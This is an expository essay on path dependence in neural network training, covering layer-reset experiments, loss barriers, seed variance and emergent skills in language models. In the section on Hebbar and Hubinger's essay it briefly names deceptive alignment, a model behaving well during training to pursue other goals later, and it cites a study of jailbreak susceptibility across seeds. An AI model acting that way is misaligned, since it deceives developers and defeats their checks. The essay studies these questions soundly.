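When a convex loss has flat directions, a path of constant training loss can join layers that respond differently to inputs absent from the training data. In the two-by-two example from the section on the other layers, the original and retrained matrices agreed on all the training data but not on the new input $(0, 1)$. Every weighted average of the two also gives the next layer the correct value on the training data, so the training loss is zero along the whole line between them. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, a barrier separates networks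 with the same function and the same mechanism. Matching the neurons removes that barrier, but no reordering makes the two matrices agree on the new input.

Kiss and colleagues found that two networks can still make different predictions after matching. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks, 16 times wider than normal, on CIFAR-10 and matched them in pairs. Averaging the predictions of a pair raised accuracy from about 95.0% for individual networks to 95.8%, which could not have happened if the matched networks had made the same predictions.

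Kiss and colleagues were mainly interested in a small peak in test accuracy near each end of the line, which is separate from the loss barrier. Moving a network's weights a tenth of the way towards its matched partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Moving towards an unmatched partner lowered it slightly, and moving the same distance in a random direction had almost no effect.

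The partner's weights helped, but the moved network's predictions suggest that little of this help came from picking up the partner's particular answers. On average, the moved network corrected about 60 of the first network's mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The partner had labelled 41 of those images correctly, and an unrelated network had labelled almost as many, 39, correctly.

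## What the experiment shows about path dependence

Resetting a layer erases only that layer's training history, so the experiment can test some kinds of path dependence, but testing others requires training whole networks more than once.

### Eight properties under one name

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, discuss path dependence because of its importance for alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. They list eight properties and suspect, without proof, that these tend to occur together:

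- Variance across runs: how much do finished models differ if only the seed changes?
- Sensitivity to the setup: how much do they differ if two laboratories follow the same broad recipe with different details?
- Distinct clusters: do the differences form a few separate groups or a continuous range?
- Stability of clusters: does a model join one group early in training and stay there?
- Prediction from mid-training: can someone who inspects a half-trained model tell how it will turn out?
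- Sensitivity to early interventions: does a small amount of special training early on change the final model?
- Survival of circuits: do the mechanisms that form early remain, or does later training replace them?
- A closed-form rule: can one tell which of two solutions training will find by inspecting the solutions alone, without following the order in which things are learned?

Several of these matter for checking a model during training. Suppose a developer can verify that a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is fairly simple. The result probably still holds for the finished model if the early circuits survive, but the developer can no longer rely on it if a late change replaces them. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case in which two rival mechanisms seem to settle the outcome until a third appears late in training and destroys both. The effect of an intervention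 halfway through training, such as practice on deliberately difficult examples, could disappear in the same way.

High path dependence also causes problems. Two laboratories could follow nearly the same recipe and get models with different safety properties, so we would learn little about one model by testing the other. It would also be hard to design a training process that reliably finds a particular kind of solution, such as the simplest one. Arguments about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later, often rely on path dependence.

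Hebbar and Hubinger point out that using a single scale from low to high path dependence means assuming that consistency over time and consistency between runs are opposites. In that case, if a half-trained model is a good guide to its own final state, another run should be a poor guide to it. They leave open whether this assumption is true.

### Agreement between seeds and sensitivity to intervention

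One reader of the essay offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another took the other side, citing a two-layer network of 500 neurons. When about the first 100 steps of training included a penalty on the size of the weights, the network learned a different boundary between its two classes than it did without the penalty. The difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

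This reader argued that agreement between seeds can't settle whether training is path-dependent. If all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts lead to the same kind of model, chance will almost never produce the rare kind. But selecting it takes only about 50 bits, since $2^{50}$ is about $10^{15}$, and a simple intervention can easily supply that much. The first reader replied that they agreed on the facts and disagreed about the term, and wouldn't call a process path-dependent if the path makes no difference across the starts that ordinary training uses.

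The two meanings call for different reset experiments. Drawing the new weights at random tests how much the outcome varies under ordinary conditions. To test sensitivity to intervention, the experimenter would choose the new weights deliberately, for instance by copying a layer that follows a different rule. A layer could return to its original function from every random draw yet keep the other rule when it starts from the copied weights.

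Random draws can also miss rare outcomes. If a fraction $p$ of draws leads to a different function, the chance that $n$ draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If ten draws all return to the original function, $p$ could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 80 such draws, the upper limit is just under 4%.

Robert Kirk, another commenter, doubted that one answer would hold for all of machine learning and proposed asking about each training process separately. Hubinger agreed. A further comment suggested "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours", which fits much of the later evidence.

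### What the other layers carry over

Even if many random draws all lead to the same function, the other layers still come from one particular training run.

Suppose one run of the two-weight network ends at $(2, 0.5)$ and another at $(0.5, 2)$. If an experimenter resets the second weight and freezes the first, retraining always returns the second weight to 0.5 in one network and to 2 in the other. Both networks recover their original function perfectly every time, but the second layer halves its input in one and doubles it in the other, only because the original runs left the first weight at different values.

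In general, let $Y$ be some measurement of the retrained layer, and let $H$ stand for the other layers. Over many networks and many resets of each, the variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_H\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid H)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid H]\big)$$

The first part is the average variance within a network, and the second is the variance between networks. If the two solutions above are equally common and $Y$ is the retrained weight, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.56. Resetting a single network many times would miss all of the variance in this example. Estimating both parts requires resetting several networks that started from different seeds.

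If a reset layer regains the original loss but not the original function, and the controls described earlier rule out the retraining recipe as the cause, then more than one function can achieve that loss even with the neighbouring layers in place. The difference may be harmless, for example if the original and retrained layers' outputs differ only in directions that later layers don't use. If the layer relearns its original function from its original starting values but not from new random ones, its initialisation still matters after the rest of the network has finished training.

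| Property | What resetting one layer can test | What needs full training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Spread over new random weights, given the other layers | Spread when all starting weights and the data order vary |
| Sensitivity to the setup | Effect of the retraining recipe | Effect of the original recipe |
| Distinct clusters | Whether retrained layers fall into groups | Whether whole models do |
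| Stability of clusters | How much of a layer one can replace before it ends up elsewhere | Whether a model joins a group early and stays |
| Prediction from mid-training | Nothing directly | Comparison of half-trained and finished models in several runs |
| Early interventions | The effect of a reset partway through training | The effect of other interventions, such as special examples |
| Survival of circuits | Whether circuits in other layers survive joint retraining | Whether early circuits survive ordinary training |
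| Closed-form rule | At most a counterexample | Predictions tested on many runs and tasks |

Partial resets would test whether the clusters are stable. The experimenter blends the original layer with random weights and retrains it, then repeats this with a larger random share each time until the layer no longer relearns its original function. If there are two stable clusters, the result should change abruptly at some threshold.

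### How early a run settles

Frankle and colleagues trained a whole network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. If there is no barrier, the first $k$ steps have already determined which basin the run ends in.

When they split the runs at the very start, all but the smallest network had a barrier so high that the blended networks were reduced to guessing. Splitting later removed the barrier:

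| Network | Task | Share of training after which copies share a basin |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use test error. By training error, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 didn't settle within the range Frankle and colleagues tested. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with full-length training after every split, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

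This is good evidence that the choice of basin is stable after an early stage of training, but weaker evidence that particular behaviours are, because networks in the same basin can still make different predictions.

Kwok and colleagues removed all training noise, so their two copies differed only in the disturbance to one copy's weights. At the start of training, changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 produced a barrier between the finished copies, even though the change was far smaller than the usual rounding differences between computers. Waiting until 0.5% of the way through training greatly reduced the effect. Halfway through, only the largest disturbance they tried, about 10% of the network's size at initialisation, still produced a barrier.

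Reordering the neurons didn't lower these barriers, and networks with higher barriers between them had less similar activations in their last block. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions. A wider, shallower network with a slower increase in the learning rate was more stable, but no combination of settings removed the sensitivity at the start of training.

This extreme sensitivity is of little use for steering a model, because changing one weight sends the run to a different basin but nobody can predict which one. An early intervention is useful for steering only if it pushes different runs in the same direction.

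### How large a disturbance is a reset?

Kwok and colleagues divide the length of a disturbance by $\sqrt V$, the typical length of the whole weight vector at initialisation, so a disturbance of size 1 is as long as a typical initial weight vector. This scale allows a rough comparison with a reset.

Suppose the network has $L$ layers of equal size, each with an expected squared length of $V/L$ at initialisation. A reset replaces the trained weights $W$ with fresh random weights $W'$ that average zero and are independent of $W$. The expected squared length of the change is then

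$$\mathbb{E}\lVert W'-W\rVert^2 = \frac{V}{L} + \lVert W\rVert^2 \ge \frac{V}{L}$$

so the size of the reset is at least about $1/\sqrt L$. For 12 layers this is 0.29, and if the trained layer is still as long as it was at initialisation, the figure is 0.41. Both are well above the 0.1 at which late barriers appeared. A network would need about 100 equal layers to bring the lower bound down to 0.1.

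Joint retraining after a reset therefore plausibly ends in a different basin, but this is a rough inference. Kwok and colleagues disturbed weights throughout the network, whereas a reset changes one layer and leaves the others trained. They also found that random changes did less harm than changes of the same size along a training gradient, so the direction of a change matters. In the averaging experiments in the previous section, large changes to one layer of a trained ResNet often did no damage.

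The estimate doesn't apply to a layer reset to its own starting values, because training may have moved that layer only slightly. It is also of little use for frozen retraining, in which the other layers can't move to another basin.

### Fine-tuning from the same weights

Like the original and reset networks, networks fine-tuned from the same trained weights share a long training history. According to Kwok and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Neyshabur and colleagues found that such networks generally end in the same basin, but Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of BERT did not all do this.

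Kwok and colleagues found that some image networks are very stable under small disturbances. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned pairs of copies on CIFAR-10 after slightly disturbing one copy. When the network was fully pretrained, disturbances of up to 1% of the initial scale left no measurable barrier between the copies. Their weights still ended up about 40 units apart, and the distance was nearly the same when the disturbance was a thousand times smaller. So even a tiny change can keep a network from recovering the same weights while leaving it in the same basin.

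More pretraining didn't always make fine-tuning more stable. The team took one BERT model after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned each version on several language tasks. The version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of them: judging whether a passage answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The team saw the same trend when they fine-tuned versions of the language model OLMo-1B, pretrained on 4 billion to 3 trillion tokens, on school mathematics.

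Long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, though this is speculation. Whatever the cause, an experimenter can't assume that a language model will return more reliably after a reset just because it trained longer.

### Models from different seeds

Different seeds often make little difference to overall performance. Jordan (2024) showed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that the accuracy of standard image networks varies noticeably from run to run on a fixed test set, but is nearly the same on the wider population of images the test set is drawn from.

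Scores on some language model benchmarks vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Their accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed and the data order stayed fixed. Their perplexity was relatively stable, so a model can regain its old perplexity without regaining all its abilities.

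Individual answers differ more than average scores. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. To compare answers on multiple-choice questions, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

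$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

On two science tests, kappa between seeds ended at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it is for random guesses among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds at each of the same model sizes and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. The predictions became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, as the models learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, and slowly converged again over the rest of the 143,000 steps.

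Runs of the larger models became similar faster. Runs of the smallest ended about as different as they had begun, and on rare words the models were more different than at the start. Comparing runs at different times can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. At step 256, the seed would have seemed to have almost no effect, but the runs became most different just after that.

How a model responds to unsafe requests also depends on its pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between models with the same pretraining run but different safety-training seeds, and at 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed. Models pretrained with the same seed on different hardware were barely more alike than models pretrained with different seeds, which fits the extreme sensitivity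 that Kwok and colleagues found at the start of training.

### Skills that some runs learn and others don't

Seeds can also affect whether and when a skill appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same Pythia runs on continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to. All ten models with 160 million and 410 million weights did, but at different points in training. In each run the skill appeared suddenly, as several attention heads learned which positions to attend to.

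To check the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on the model from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning the patterns was the main obstacle. A reset attention layer may face the same obstacle. If retraining stops too soon, layers started from some random draws will have learned the right pattern and others won't, so they will look like two clusters even if more training would bring them all to the same function.

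In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay, Neel Nanda had cited the same kind of mechanism, induction heads, as evidence against path dependence, because they form suddenly and at around the same point of training in models of many sizes. The Pythia results are compatible with this if individual skills vary around a consistent typical time. The larger models were consistent in whether they learned the skill but not in when they learned it, and a single scale of path dependence would not distinguish the two.

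Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, came closest to resetting a layer many times with different random weights. They gave the final attention layer and output layer of the language model Qwen2.5 new random weights, then trained all the weights on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. Every version started with the same weights in the other layers, so differences between versions trained on the same mixture came from the new random weights and any other random choices in retraining.

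For the model with half a billion weights, the share of multiple-choice data strongly affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 5%, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. With 10%, the versions split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around the guessing level or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with 10%.

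The loss on the test questions also fell into two clusters, so the split was not just a result of counting answers as right or wrong. The training loss had only one cluster, which means two versions could look equally well retrained by their overall loss when only one of them could answer the questions.

This is direct evidence for distinct clusters after a partial reset, but it concerns performance and doesn't show whether any of the new attention layers computed what the original one had. The MMLU score also didn't fully return to the original model's level, and the retraining data differed from the data used in the first run.

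Zhao and colleagues also found clusters in small models that they trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can bark will run" becomes "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" With one mixture of training data, most of the six-layer models learned the correct rule perfectly, but some always followed the simpler rule.

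Three-layer models trained on the same data mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Greater size let each model follow one rule consistently, but the seed determined which rule, so increasing size doesn't always make runs more alike.

### The recipe can preserve or erase the starting point

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) supports Kirk's view that path dependence is a property of a training process. The researchers trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different sizes. With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% for small starting weights to 59% for large ones. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely reduced the gap.

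With Adam, the gap shrank from about 26 points to 4. With a standard, well-tuned recipe that combined stochastic gradient descent with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered images, it disappeared. Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes is the wrong measure of how much a network has forgotten. For weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and learning rates $\eta_k$, the relevant quantity is

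$$\mathcal{T} = \lambda\sum_k \eta_k$$

A weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about $e^{-\mathcal{T}}$ times its starting value. If $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are both 0.01, it keeps 37% of that value after 10,000 steps and under 1% after 50,000. Retraining a reset layer briefly at a low learning rate is therefore likely to leave traces of its random initialization, which a different training recipe could remove. The gap disappeared, but this doesn't prove that the networks computed the same function, because the comparison used only average accuracy at each starting size.

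Other experiments deliberately changed early training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), language models trained on artificial sequences of matching brackets before training on ordinary text. Without the bracket stage, average benchmark scores varied by 0.5 points across three seeds. Adding it raised the scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. This matches the pattern from the readers' debate, in which results vary little across seeds but a deliberate change still shifts them. The effect on a grammar test was much less reliable, ranging from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

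*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that the order of training affects the resulting model. The experiment used DPO, a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier version. One group of models trained for 200 steps with $\beta = 0.01$, and another trained for 200 steps with $\beta = 0.02$ and then 200 with $\beta = 0.01$. On a measure of logical ability, the first group averaged 0.29 and the second −0.12. The experiment used only five seeds. The second group also trained for twice as long, so the extra steps could explain the difference. A group trained for 400 steps with $\beta = 0.01$ would have tested this.

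### When the model produces its own data

Ordinary language-model training draws text from a fixed collection, so a model's early mistakes don't change what it trains on later. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine its training data. One reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's essay expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence.

Feedback can amplify chance. Suppose two answers to a question earn the same reward, and a model keeps a counter for each, both starting at 1. It chooses an answer with probability proportional to its counter, then adds 1 to that counter. If the first two choices are both A, which happens in a third of runs, the counters are at 3 and 1, and the expected long-run share of A is 75%. Across all runs, the long-run share of A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the model learned instead from a fixed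 dataset with equal numbers of both answers, every run would end near 50%.

Real algorithms can weaken this effect. Many reinforce an answer only if it earns more than the average reward, so they would favour neither answer here. Others encourage the model to keep trying alternatives. The feedback is more serious when the model has stopped visiting the situation that contains the better option, because it collects no data there that could correct its behaviour.

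Resetting a layer also leaves an agent's stored experience intact. The Rainbow agent's old replay buffer, which sped up the recovery of one reset layer, held moves the agent had chosen with the original layer. Even a return to the original function would therefore partly reflect the agent's past behaviour.

Kirk notes that different random seeds often lead to very different results in reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that feedback is the cause, since the starting weights differ too. A reset experiment could separate the two. The experimenter would give the same layer the same new random weights in two copies of an agent, then let one copy learn from its own play and train the other on a recording of the original agent's play. If only the second copy recovered the original function, the difference in data would be responsible. The published reset experiments on game-playing agents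 recorded scores but not layer outputs, so they can't show whether the layer recovered its original function.
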